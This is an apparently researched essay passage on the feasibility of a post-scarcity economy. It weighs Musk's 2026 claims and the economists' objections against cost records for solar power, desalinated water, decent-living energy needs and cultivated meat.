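# Whether a post-scarcity economy without wage labour is feasible

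## What post-scarcity means and who argues for and against it

A post-scarcity economy is a hypothetical economy in which goods are so plentiful that people can have them at little or no cost. Advocates disagree about which goods would have to be plentiful, and how plentiful. Some mean only subsistence, which is the food, water, shelter, energy and basic services a person needs for a decent life, while others mean almost everything. Most also expect machines to take over the work, which would end wage labour (work done for pay by people who depend on that pay to live), and a few expect money to disappear too. Economists have mostly doubted that money would disappear, though some have shared the hope about work. John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that people a century later would work about fifteen hours a week.

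The version of post-scarcity now in the news comes from Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), its editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked how his companies would be making money in ten years. "Money won't matter in 2036," Musk answered. He argues that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, and would no longer need it if AI and robots supplied more of these than anyone could consume. Work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables when the shop sells better ones.

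Beddoes then asked what people who lost their jobs would live on. Musk's answer was a "universal high income", paid in cheques from the US Treasury. Beddoes objected that cheques with no revenue behind them cause inflation. Musk replied that inflation depends on the ratio of money to goods, so prices fall if output grows faster than the money supply. For example, if output grew elevenfold while the money supply grew fivefold, and people spent their money at the same rate as before, prices would drop to a little under half their old level. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to an economy that still has prices, where people still have good reason to care how much money they receive.

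Musk's forecast has also changed. In January, he predicted that work would be optional in ten to twenty years (Rogelberg, 2026). In June, he suggested that mass and energy could eventually replace dollars, which sounds more like a new currency than the end of currency (Business Today, 2026). By September, he said only that it was "not clear" that money would matter (Fore, 2026).

Fredrik N. G. Andersson, an economist at Lund University, gives one of the clearer replies in *Musk, Marx and a future without money*, published by the university's school of economics and management (LUSEM). Andersson considers the idea worth taking seriously but the ten-year date much easier to question. Andersson accepts that money is largely a response to scarcity, and that a radical fall in scarcity would change what money is for. But robots that can build millions of homes cannot create more land in central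 Stockholm, and energy, many natural resources, and people's time and attention are also finite. When several people want the same limited resources, "someone has to decide who gets to use them". A Swedish version of the reply, *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026), adds beachfront plots, Van Goghs and particular vintages of wine to the list of things in limited supply.

### The argument for post-scarcity, step by step

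Musk argues mainly from robots. Other advocates start from energy. Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Energy becomes very cheap, because sunlight, wind and the heat of the earth cost nothing to collect once the equipment is in place.
2. Cheap energy makes fresh water, food and materials cheap, since desalination, synthetic food production and metal refining all consume a lot of it.
3. Machines supply the labour, so wages drop out of the cost of making and delivering things.
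4. Subsistence then costs almost nothing to produce.
5. So nobody need earn it.

The first three steps are claims about costs, which cost records can support or undermine. The fourth follows only if energy and labour make up nearly all of the cost of subsistence. They don't for a house in a large city, where much of the cost is land.

The fifth step needs a premise about politics. Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor who is otherwise optimistic about AI, supplied it when he replied to Musk that money will stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla fears that a small elite will thrive while everyone else loses their income. From the left, Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, object that Musk confuses the ability to produce something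 with the right to have it. They point out that the world already grows enough food for everyone, and people still starve. That seems right, and it means the argument for post-scarcity is incomplete unless it explains who owns the machines or who pays for the handouts.

Even with the political premise added, the argument supports a conclusion only about subsistence. To show that money could end, it would have to cover scarce goods such as flats in central Stockholm as well as necessities such as bread.

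### Bookchin, Fresco and Bastani

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1965), in *Towards a Liberatory Technology*, thought that the technology of the 1950s had already opened the way to an "almost workless era" in which machines could provide most of the means of life. Nineteenth-century socialists and anarchists had both assumed that goods would be scarce and work hard after the revolution, so somebody would have to share out both. Marx gave that job to a temporary workers' state, while anarchists trusted custom and mutual aid. Bookchin found neither answer convincing and thought machines had made the question obsolete, because a state could no longer justify itself by the need to manage scarcity.

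In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), Bookchin argued that post-scarcity means both an abundance of goods and the kind of life and social relations that those goods support. In his account, some work would remain, and people would take turns doing it.

Bookchin observed that in many industries it was cheaper to use people than machines, and he blamed the profit motive. An economist might question that explanation. A machine may cost more than the worker it replaces because the steel, engineers and electricity that go into it are badly needed elsewhere, and a society without profit would face the same choice about where to send them.

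In *Designing the Future* (2007), the designer Jacque Fresco proposed a "resource-based economy", in which people have access to whatever they need without money, credits, barter or debt. Planners would first survey the world population's needs, such as housing, food, water and health care, and compare them with the planet's resources. They would then build up clean energy on a huge scale (Fresco liked geothermal plants, turbines in the Gulf Stream and a dam across the Bering Strait) and automate most jobs as fast as possible. Fresco doubted that people would choose this system while the present one still worked for them, and expected the change to require a collapse.

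Fresco's main argument is a thought experiment in which all the world's money vanishes overnight. The topsoil and the factories would still be there, so people could still make what they need. This shows that money is not itself wealth, but it leaves open how people would decide what to grow and what to make. Economists think prices guide those decisions.

Aaron Bastani, a British journalist who co-founded the left-wing outlet Novara Media, made the most recent of the three proposals. Exeposé's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), an interview about Bastani's book of the same name, sets out its central idea that information, which costs roughly nothing to copy, is becoming the most important ingredient in production. Solar power, cultured meat and gene editing should therefore follow music and film towards what Bastani calls "extreme supply", unless firms use patents and similar devices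 to keep them artificially scarce. Medicines support this argument best, since a large part of a patented drug's price is unrelated to the cost of making another pill. The argument works less well for goods that consist mostly of physical materials, such as bread, because a bakery can copy a recipe for nothing but still needs flour for each loaf.

Bastani, who advocates luxury for all, concedes a good deal of the economists' case by saying that the earth alone cannot supply it. According to Dale (2019), in the hostile review *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, Bastani's book makes asteroid mining a precondition of the scheme, because the earth's own minerals would leave a post-capitalist society in "conditions of abiding scarcity". Dale, who teaches politics, calls the book entertaining but absurd.

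The three differ a lot over institutions. Bookchin and Fresco want no buying and selling at all. Bastani's programme is milder. Truthdig's *So-Called Luxury Communists Envision a Post-Work Society Ahead* quotes demands for a working week of ten or twelve hours, a guaranteed social wage and guaranteed housing. The social wage and short working week suggest that money and jobs would remain, at least at first.

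Bookchin would abolish private property, and Fresco would treat the world's resources as everyone's common heritage. Bastani wants common ownership of whatever is automated. Dale gives Bastani's book some credit for its case for worker-owned firms and local finance.

Advocates of post-scarcity disagree most sharply over the state. Bookchin rejects both the state and central planning, and wants small self-governing communities. Fresco wants technical planning for the entire planet. Bastani needs a fairly active government to run universal basic services and a green industrial policy. In Musk's version, private firms would produce the abundance and the Treasury would send people money.

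### The economists' objection

Four terms carry most of the argument, and they are easy to mix up.

In economics, a resource is **scarce** when it has more uses than it can serve at once, so choosing one use means giving up another. A rich family with one oven still faces scarcity if two dishes need different temperatures at six o'clock.

**Opportunity cost** is the value of the best alternative you give up when you use a resource one way. If you spend Saturday painting a friend's fence and would otherwise have taken your children to the beach, the opportunity cost is the day at the beach, even though no money changed hands.

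**Marginal cost** is the cost of producing one more unit. Carrying one more passenger on a half-empty bus costs the company almost nothing, even though running the bus is expensive.

**A free good** is available in any quantity people want at no opportunity cost to society. Outdoor air is the usual example, because breathing it leaves no less for anyone else. A school lunch that is free to the pupil is not a free good, because the cooks' time and the flour could have been used for something else.

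Advocates of post-scarcity mostly talk about marginal cost and the price to the user, while economists mostly talk about opportunity cost. Both can be right about the same good. Suppose a city makes its buses free. Carrying one more passenger on a half-empty bus costs the city almost nothing, and the passenger pays nothing, as the advocates say. At rush hour the fare is still zero, but taking the last place on a bus has an opportunity cost, because someone else can't board.

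At its simplest, the objection is that land, energy and human time will always have more than one use. Better technology gets more out of each of them, but it doesn't remove the competing uses and often adds new ones, so someone still has to choose among them and give something up. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) makes the milder claim that advanced AI would change which kind of scarcity matters without ending scarcity. The economist Alec Nove defined abundance, roughly, as enough of everything at a zero price to leave no reasonable person wanting more, which is a demanding standard to meet if scarcity has to end completely.

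The objection is strong, but it proves less than people sometimes think. An opportunity cost can be small. If feeding everyone took one per cent of a country's land, energy and labour, food would not be a free good in the economist's sense, but the country could easily give it away. The need to choose who gets what also does not by itself mean that anyone has to pay. Families share an oven without charging each other, and queues, lotteries, rotas and votes can all settle the choice. Whether such methods could run a whole economy is a separate question. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that they could not, because planners without money prices cannot compare the costs of different ways of making things.

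### Three separate questions

People who argue about post-scarcity tend to conflate three questions: whether everyone can have enough to live on without earning it, whether production can work without wage labour, and whether an economy can work without money.

A retired bus driver in a market economy can live without earning if a state pension covers rent, food and heating. The driver still depends every day on bakers, nurses and power station staff who work for wages, and still needs money to pay the landlord. A government could try to put every adult in this position with a basic income, a regular payment with no work requirement. If it succeeded, everyone could subsist without earning, but the country would still have wages and prices.

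Other combinations are also conceivable. If machines did all the work and a few people owned them, production would need no wage labour, but everyone else might have nothing to live on, which is roughly Khosla's fear. A commune might use no money among its members but still refuse food to those who didn't work. Musk's universal high income, taken literally, would provide subsistence without earning and production without wage labour, but people would still rely on money from the government.

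Separating the questions also makes the gap between Musk and Andersson look smaller. Andersson allows that labour may stop being a binding constraint on the economy, and Gudmundsson reports that Andersson thinks it reasonable to expect a basic income or shorter working hours. But Andersson denies that money will disappear. The Van Gogh and the vintage wine are good evidence that it won't, but very weak evidence about whether everyone could eat without a job. Housing is the awkward case, because shelter is part of subsistence but has to stand on land that other people may want.

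## Cost records for renewable electricity and desalinated water

The argument for post-scarcity starts with cheap energy, which advocates expect to make water and then food cheap. Good cost records for electricity and water support this argument on solar panels, batteries and drinking water, but much less on power at night or water for crops.

### The fall in solar, wind and battery costs

Analysts usually compare power sources by levelised cost, which is the full cost of building, financing and running a plant over its life, divided by all the electricity it produces. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body, has long published these costs. Its latest report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora 2026), puts the average for new large solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour, 89 per cent less than in 2010. That is 4.4 cents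 per kilowatt-hour, which is enough electricity to run a small heater for an hour. New onshore wind cost $33 per megawatt-hour, down 71 per cent, and offshore wind cost $78, down 63 per cent. Large batteries cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, some 95 per cent less than in 2010 and nearly a third less than in 2024.

The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich governments, also reports in *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels* that about 80 per cent of the world's solar and wind output now costs less than power from coal or gas.

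China lowers these averages a lot. Excluding China, solar averages $55 and onshore wind $51. Hydropower and geothermal power, which can run at night, have become more expensive since 2010, by 41 and 53 per cent respectively.

Costs have fallen a great deal, but it is harder to say whether they will keep falling. Engineers describe the trend with a learning curve, on which cost drops by a roughly constant percentage each time the world's total installed capacity doubles. For solar, Dardour and colleagues estimate that percentage at about 34. The world had around 40 gigawatts of solar in 2010 and 2,392 at the end of 2025, which is almost six doublings. Six cuts of 34 per cent would lower the cost by a little over 90 per cent, and the recorded cost of installing solar fell by 88 per cent. This close fit is expected, because the curve was estimated from the same data.

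Another six doublings would need about 150,000 gigawatts of panels, which would generate about seven times the electricity the world now uses. The next 88 per cent fall in cost will therefore take much longer than the last, if it happens at all. Dardour and colleagues project that installing a kilowatt of solar will cost $407 in 2030 and $351 in 2035, down from $667 in 2025. The IEA also expects costs to fall more slowly, by about 40 per cent between 2024 and 2035, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*.

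Today's low solar prices may be partly temporary. Solar module prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that they were selling close to cost. Investment in clean-energy factories has since halved.

### What free sunlight leaves to pay for

Once a solar farm is running, each additional kilowatt-hour costs almost nothing to produce. Nearly all the expense comes before the farm generates any electricity, and someone has to finance it.

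Interest rates strongly affect the cost of solar power. The average solar plant of 2025 cost $667 per kilowatt and ran at 16 per cent of its full power over the year, so each kilowatt produced about 1,400 kilowatt-hours. If the plant lasts 25 years and the money is interest-free, construction alone costs about $19 per megawatt-hour. This rises to about $27 with interest at 3 per cent above inflation, which is roughly the rate in IRENA's model for the United States or Australia, and to about $52 at 10 per cent, which is typical of the riskiest countries.

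In 2025 the cost of installing solar fell by about 6 per cent, but the cost of its electricity stayed at $44, largely because borrowing became more expensive. A society without money could abolish interest payments, but it would still have to supply the glass, steel and labour up front and wait years for most of the power.

Financing also helps to explain why many people lack electricity even though the world average price is low. About 730 million people still had none in 2024, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where sunshine is plentiful but cheap loans are scarce.

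Levelised cost excludes most grid costs. In the first half of 2026, Spain curtailed, or discarded, about 2,391 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity, roughly 3 per cent of what was available, because its network could not safely carry it, according to the *European Price Sensitive Curtailment Report* (2026), published by the data firm Montel. Households in the European Union paid about 29 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in early 2025, several times what a new solar farm needs to charge, because their bills also cover wires, supply costs and taxes.

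Land and materials are smaller costs, but they don't fall to zero. A solar farm takes very roughly two hectares per megawatt, and although desert is cheap, land near cities often isn't. Batteries need lithium and other metals, whose prices rebounded in early 2026.

### Free at noon and dear at night

On Europe's wholesale markets, where power companies buy from generators, the price of electricity now regularly drops below zero, which means sellers pay buyers to take the power. In April 2026 the French price fell to zero or below at some point on 90 per cent of days, according to pv magazine's *Negative electricity prices in France hit a new record* (2026). The daily low averaged −€33 per megawatt-hour and the daily high averaged €111. At 2 pm on 26 April, the price was −€479.

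France had more than 800 hours of zero or negative electricity prices between January and early October, according to *France hits record 800 hours of negative, zero electricity prices* (2026). That is roughly one hour in eight.

Sellers accept such prices because many French solar farms have contracts that pay them regardless of the market price, and nuclear plants can reduce their output only so far. When demand is low on a sunny spring weekend, there is too much power.

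Prices in the same market are high a few hours later. RTE, the French grid operator, calculates that the gap between a day's highest and lowest price averaged €27 per megawatt-hour in 2019 and €90 in 2025. Midday prices used to stay fairly high but now dip. The price also exceeded €100 in 1,807 hours of 2025, mostly in winter, when gas plants were running at high output.

Electricity can be expensive even when it is sunny. On 24 June 2026, during a heatwave, air conditioners pushed up French demand while warm rivers limited the cooling of nuclear plants. The electricity price stayed near €95 at midday and passed €300 in the evening.

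Spain had over 600 hours of negative electricity prices in the first half of 2026, up from about 460 a year earlier, while Germany had 299, down from 389. But German generators switched off 1,463 gigawatt-hours of renewable power, up from 1,216, because newer plants lose their subsidy when the price goes negative. The surplus can therefore grow even when the number of negative hours falls.

Electricity that a solar farm would otherwise waste is about as close to a free good as anything industry produces, since using it deprives nobody. It is a real example for advocates of a post-scarcity economy, but these surpluses last only a few hours at a time. Households mostly don't benefit from them because they tend to pay rates set in advance (Fortune, 2026). Household electricity prices in the European Union were only 1.5 per cent lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier.

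Batteries will narrow the gap between noon and evening electricity prices. Storing noon power for the evening gives it a second use, which raises the noon price and lowers the evening price. In Australia, new batteries helped to triple the amount of electricity moved from daytime to evening in early 2026, which eased price surges, according to IEA findings quoted in Climate Control News' *Local energy prices plummet* (2026). Germany is much further behind. *Solar Power on the Rise Across Europe* (2026), from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, puts the country's storage at 29.3 gigawatt-hours, enough to cover average demand for about half an hour.

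### The price of solar power around the clock

IRENA has also estimated the cost of a steady supply of solar power. *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) models solar farms with extra panels and enough batteries to deliver a constant output all year, and calculates the price at which each would cover its costs while meeting 95 per cent of demand. At good sites, that price was $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020.

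Supplying solar power around the clock can more than double its cost. At a hypothetical site near Las Vegas, ordinary solar power would cost $43 per megawatt-hour and round-the-clock solar power $113. Costs were lower at the best sites outside the United States, where finance and grid connections cost less. In Abu Dhabi, the Al Dhafra project will use 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply one gigawatt continuously, at an estimated $70 per megawatt-hour.

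The last few per cent of reliability are expensive. Batteries that fill and empty every day recover their cost, but a battery kept for one bad week in January sits idle for the rest of the year. Dardour and colleagues found that the severity and length of the worst periods of low sunshine affected the cost of steady power far more than average sunshine did. Their model used a single year of weather for each site, so it could easily have missed a worse period.

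In another respect, the estimates are too high, because a national grid does not need every solar farm to be steady. It can combine sun with wind, hydropower and imports, and shift some demand to midday. Dardour and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on the cost of coping with variable supply. It seems fair to conclude that a sunny country can have nearly continuous solar power for 5 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour before delivery. That is cheap and competitive with new gas plants, but well above zero.

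The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that the world will use 30,700 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2027, up from 28,600 in 2025, partly because of data centres, industry, cooling and electric cars. Data centres need power day and night, so they compete for the more expensive round-the-clock supply. Their orders have contributed to a worldwide shortage of gas turbines, which Dardour and colleagues say has roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt.

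Data centres are also hard to outbid for electricity. A gigawatt running all year at $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $600 million, while the chips and buildings that use it cost tens of billions. Rather than leave that hardware idle, an operator would pay several times the going rate for power, which a farmer pumping water could not afford. If AI and robots are to replace human labour, as Musk expects, they will use the same electricity that is meant to make water and food nearly free.

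### How desalination works and what it costs

Most new desalination plants use reverse osmosis. When a membrane that lets water through but blocks salt separates fresh water from seawater, fresh water seeps into the seawater. Osmotic pressure is the pressure that would just stop this seepage, and for ordinary seawater it is about 27 bar, or 27 times atmospheric pressure. When pumps push on the seawater harder than that, water flows the other way and leaves the salt behind.

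This sets a minimum energy that no membrane can beat. Energy is pressure times volume, so pushing one cubic metre (1,000 litres) through at 27 bar takes 2.7 megajoules, or 0.75 kilowatt-hours. That applies only to the first drops, though. As fresh water leaves, the remaining brine gets saltier and its osmotic pressure climbs. If a plant turns a fraction *r* of its seawater into fresh water, the average minimum is

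0.75 × (1/*r*) × ln(1/(1 − *r*)) kilowatt-hours per cubic metre.

Plants commonly recover about half, and with *r* = 0.5 the formula gives a little over 1 kilowatt-hour. *The Future of Seawater Desalination* (Elimelech and Phillip, 2011), a review in *Science*, gives 1.06.

Real desalination plants use more energy than the theoretical minimum. A simple plant applies one pressure throughout, which must exceed the final brine's osmotic pressure of 54 bar, and this alone raises the minimum to about 1.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Pumps waste some energy, and cleaning the incoming seawater and treating the product water use more. Good modern plants need roughly 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre in total, compared with 15 or more in the 1970s. Engineers have already made most of the possible energy savings, so any future collapse in the price of desalinated water would have to come from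 something else.

Contract prices for desalinated water have also fallen a long way. In 2020 the winning bid for Israel's Sorek 2 plant was about 41 US cents per cubic metre. In 2023 the Saudi company ACWA Power agreed to supply Dubai from its Hassyan plant for about 37 cents, a world record low at the time. Both plants benefit from huge scale, cheap finance and a government buyer for decades. Water from the Carlsbad plant in California costs more than $2 per cubic metre.

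Free electricity would remove less than half of the Dubai water price. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre and the average solar price of 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 15 cents per cubic metre. The other 22 cents of the Dubai price cover the plant, membranes, chemicals, staff and interest.

Running only when power is free would make the water more expensive. If equipment accounts for 18 of those 22 cents, running eight hours a day instead of twenty-four would raise the equipment cost to 54 cents per cubic metre, because the plant would make a third as much water. The owner would save 15 cents on electricity but spend 36 more on equipment. An economy built on surplus noon power would face this problem generally, because most industrial equipment is too expensive to leave idle for much of the day.

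### Water for people and water for wheat

If one person uses 100 litres of water a day at home for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing, desalinating it takes about 0.35 kilowatt-hours, roughly enough to boil three litres in a kettle. Heating 40 of those litres for a shower takes about four times as much energy.

At the Dubai price, the water costs under 4 cents a day, or about $14 a year. At $2 per cubic metre, it would cost $73 a year. The gigawatt from Al Dhafra could desalinate household water for nearly 70 million people. Pipes, pumps and sewers add to the cost, as does lifting the water, which takes at least 0.27 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre for every 100 metres of height. But the advocates are right that technology has made household water very cheap to produce for anyone living near a coast. Where people still lack it, the obstacles are mostly pipes, finance and government.

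Zwart and Bastiaanssen (2004) reviewed field measurements from many countries and found that irrigated wheat yields about 1.1 kilograms of grain per cubic metre of water that the field gives off as vapour. A kilogram of wheat takes a little under a cubic metre, before any leaks. Rounded up to one cubic metre, that water costs 37 cents at the Dubai price.

Wheat sold on world markets for roughly 20 to 27 cents a kilogram in 2024 and 2025. The water alone would cost more than the grain, before counting seed, fertiliser, machinery or land. If rain supplied half the crop's water, the desalinated half would still cost most of what the grain sold for. The electricity alone, at 15 cents, would take more than half of the grain's price.

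If better technology reached the thermodynamic minimum for a plant that recovers half its seawater, the electricity would cost just under 5 cents, which a farmer might be able to afford. But the equipment would still have to be paid for, and wheat grown with desalinated water would compete with rain-fed wheat, whose water is free to the farmer, though the land is not.

A society might still be able to afford wheat grown with desalinated water. Someone living entirely on wheat would eat about 0.7 kilograms a day, and the water to grow it would cost about 26 cents, or $95 a year. A rich country could pay that without much trouble, and a desert state worried about blockades might choose to. Growing the world's whole wheat crop of some 800 million tonnes this way would take around 2,800 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly a tenth of what the world uses now. The irrigated deserts that advocates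 propose are therefore possible, but they would make bread more expensive than it is today.

Desalinated water makes more economic sense for crops that earn a lot per litre of water. Growers in south-eastern Spain already use it on vegetables, since greenhouse tomatoes need only a few dozen litres per kilogram and sell for far more than wheat.

### The energy needed for a decent life

Water is a small part of subsistence. Several research groups have tried to estimate the energy required for all of a person's basic needs by listing them and calculating the energy to make and run each item.

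*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger, Rao and colleagues, 2020) estimates the energy needed to give everyone a decent standard of living in 2050. Each person would have 15 square metres of living space kept at a comfortable temperature, 50 litres of water a day, a phone, between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, and a share of schools and hospitals, and each household would have a fridge. If everyone used the most efficient technology available, the total would be about 15 gigajoules per person per year. For a population approaching ten billion, that is 149 exajoules (149 billion gigajoules), less than 40 per cent of what the world consumes now.

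An annual 15.3 gigajoules is about 4,250 kilowatt-hours, or just under 12 a day. If all of it were electricity at IRENA's round-the-clock price for sunny sites, it would cost $230 to $350 per person per year at the power station. The solar farms to generate it would cover about 60 square metres per person, or roughly the area of metropolitan France for the whole world population. These figures are large for a poor country but modest for the world as a whole, and they are probably the best quantitative support that post-scarcity writers have.

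Hickel and Sullivan (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* Using existing estimates of this kind, they calculate that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of current global energy and material use. Hickel, a prominent critic of economic growth, and Sullivan conclude that the world could end poverty by changing what it produces, without a large increase in total output.

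*Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world* (Kikstra et al., 2021) estimates that building the missing homes, roads, clinics and power lines by 2040 would take about 290 exajoules of energy, less than three-quarters of one year's global use. That looks manageable when spread over two decades.

The obvious criticism is that the standard is austere. Fifteen square metres is about a third of the average German's living space, and few Germans would willingly give up the rest. The studies estimate what people need and do not predict what they would accept. The 2020 figure also depends on efficient buildings and vehicles everywhere, including places that cannot currently finance a solar farm at a reasonable interest rate.

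Inequality is a less obvious problem. In a later paper, *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* (2022), Millward-Hopkins found that the energy requirement roughly doubles if everyone reaches the minimum while richer people go on consuming more, in something like today's proportions. The low totals therefore assume a political settlement that limits inequality as well as the technology, much as Khosla's objection to Musk would suggest.

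The studies also count energy and leave out labour, such as the nurses their hospitals need, and the price of land.

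## Cost records for synthetic food

The argument for post-scarcity depends on cheap food as well as cheap electricity and drinking water, and desalinated water is too expensive for growing wheat. Some advocates therefore want to make food in tanks instead of fields, as Bastani does with cultivated meat. Companies are trying three methods. Cultivated meat is made of animal cells grown without the animal. Precision fermentation uses microbes engineered to make a particular protein, such as the whey in milk. A newer method feeds bacteria hydrogen and carbon dioxide, then dries them into a protein-rich flour.

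Published costs for these foods are based on different kinds of evidence. A sales price shows what customers paid, which can be far less than it cost to make the food. A laboratory result comes from one tank, usually a small one. Most published figures for cultivated meat are engineering estimates, which add up the costs of a factory that nobody has built.

### How companies grow meat, and Humbird's $37

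To make cultured meat, a company starts with a few cells from an animal and looks for a line that will keep dividing. Technicians thaw a vial of these cells and move them through a series of tanks, each about ten times larger than the last, according to The Unjournal's *Cultured Meat Cost Trajectories* (2026). The cells grow in a warm liquid called the medium, which contains sugar, vitamins, salts, amino acids (the building blocks of protein) and small amounts of growth factors (proteins that make cells divide). A centrifuge then removes most of the liquid, and the company shapes the remaining paste into nuggets or mince, usually with plant protein added. Anything like a steak also needs an edible scaffold for the cells to grow on.

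The standard sceptical estimate comes from the engineer David Humbird's *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat* (2021), which describes a hypothetical factory with 24 tanks of 20,000 litres each, producing 6,800 tonnes of cells a year. The factory would cost $328 million to build, and the cells would cost $37 per kilogram.

Several biological limits keep that figure high. Animal cells double about once a day, while many bacteria double in under an hour, so a single stray bacterium can take over a tank. The factory therefore needs sterile steel and clean rooms. Animal cells also have no rigid wall, so vigorous stirring and bubbling kill them, but gentler treatment lets carbon dioxide build up until they stop growing. Ammonia from their metabolism also stops growth. An ordinary cell line would reach only 7 grams per litre before it stopped growing. Humbird assumed engineers could breed a much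 more efficient line that reaches 110 grams per litre.

Sugar and amino acids account for $19 of the $37, buildings and equipment for $12, and growth factors for $3. Filters, utilities and labour cost about $1 each. A design that continuously replaces the medium came to $51 because it needs many small tanks and expensive filters. If manufacturers could feed the cells on broken-down soya protein instead of purified amino acids, the cost would fall to $22, but no soya feed could fully replace the amino acids when Humbird wrote.

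In this breakdown, free electricity and a fully automated factory would save about $2 out of $37, which counts against the post-scarcity argument that cheap energy and robots would make food cheap. They would probably also make amino acids and stainless steel somewhat cheaper, which would save more, but that further saving depends on changes in several other industries.

Humbird assumed that cells could cost at most $25 per kilogram if ordinary shoppers were to eat them even occasionally, since processing and retail would roughly double the price. This is a generous threshold for a food meant to help feed the poor. A kilogram of cells contains about 210 grams of protein, so an adult who needs 58 grams a day would pay about $10 a day for protein if cells cost $37 per kilogram, and $6 if they cost $22.

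### Lower estimates for cultivated meat

CE Delft's *TEA of cultivated meat* (2021), from a Dutch environmental consultancy, is much more optimistic and models full-scale factories in 2030. *Entomoculture*, a study of insect cells as food, reports that CE Delft's price starts at about $149 per kilogram and falls to $5.66 after a series of rather optimistic changes to the assumed cell density, running time and cost of growth factors. It adds that CE Delft used companies' confidential data, so nobody else can reproduce the result. *Cultured meat*, a comparison by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives estimates from $1.95 to $44,500 per kilogram, a range that reflects differences in assumptions more than differences in the meat.

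Engineers often estimate the cost of a factory by multiplying the price of its main equipment by a fixed number. Humbird used 6.6. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, argues for a number between 3 and 5 in its *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis*. The objection is reasonable, but halving the multiplier would save only about $6 per kilogram, and the price of amino acids matters more.

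The best reply to Humbird, *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken* (Pasitka and colleagues, 2024), includes some laboratory evidence. Pasitka and colleagues grew chicken cells continuously for 20 days and harvested some every day. The tank reached 130 billion cells per litre and a yield of 43 per cent by weight, on a medium costing $0.63 per litre, according to the Hebrew University's *Breakthrough in Cost-Effective Production of Cultivated Meat*. Humbird had calculated a practical maximum of about 26 per cent, because a thicker culture is too hard to stir. That maximum looks too low, at least for a laboratory tank.

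The same study's cost of $6.20 per pound, or about $13.70 per kilogram, is still an engineering estimate for a hypothetical plant with 50,000 litres of capacity (Green Queen, *Cultivated Chicken for $6 Per Pound?*). *Meating the moment*, a 2025 review, adds that the figure is for a blend of plant protein and cells, and that the researchers had ties to the company Believer Meats. Believer has since gone out of business, and another producer, Upside Foods, wants its factory (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*).

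Bruce Friedrich, founder of the Good Food Institute, collects companies' cost figures in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026). The first cultivated burger cost €250,000 in 2013. Its maker, now called Mosa Meat, says costs have since fallen 100,000-fold, which Friedrich calculates is about €8 per pound (€18 per kilogram). Wildtype, which grows salmon cells, says its ingredients cost under $10 per pound. Friedrich concludes that the science works and the industry lacks only capital and clear regulation.

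That may be right, but companies seeking investors chose these figures, and the published budget of one factory suggests the opposite. GOOD Meat, a subsidiary of the food company Eat Just, planned a S$61 million ($46 million) plant in Singapore to make tens of thousands of pounds of meat a year. Even at 100,000 pounds, construction would cost about $1,000 per kilogram of yearly output, compared with $48 in Humbird's supposedly pessimistic estimate. A small first plant always has a high cost per kilogram. But the company's chief executive, Josh Tetrick, now thinks a viable plant would have to make tens of millions of pounds a year and cost about $100 million to build. At 20 million pounds, that is $11 per kilogram of yearly output, less than a quarter of Humbird's figure.

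### Where cultivated meat is on sale

GOOD Meat's Singapore plant never opened. A court officer has seized the unused equipment and will auction it on 15 December, according to *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction* (Watson, 2026). SciFi Foods, a Californian company, closed in 2024. Steakholder Foods, an Israeli company, has switched to plant-based products, and its chief executive explains the change in *If we didn’t shift, we probably wouldn’t survive* (Harvey, 2026). Investment in alternative proteins of all kinds peaked at more than $5 billion in 2021 and has since dried up, according to *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (The Week, 2026).

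Singapore was the first country to allow sales of cultivated meat, in 2020. The United States, Israel and Australia followed, and Britain allows cultivated chicken in pet food. The European Union has not approved any for human consumption. Sales are mostly promotional. *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat*, a 2026 review, reports a restaurant price of $23 for a portion of chicken in Singapore. GOOD Meat sold a frozen product there in 2024 for S$7.20 per 120 grams, but only 3 per cent of it was cultivated chicken. Neither price is a good guide to the cost of growing cells.

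Italy banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025, as did Indiana and Texas, whose bans last two years. These bans have little effect on prices today because hardly anyone can buy cultivated meat, but they make investors less willing to pay for a large factory.

### Precision fermentation

In precision fermentation, engineers copy the gene for a protein, such as a whey protein from cow's milk, into a yeast, fungus or bacterium. The microbe grows in a steel tank on sugar and usually releases the protein into the liquid around it. The manufacturer then filters out the microbes and purifies and dries the protein.

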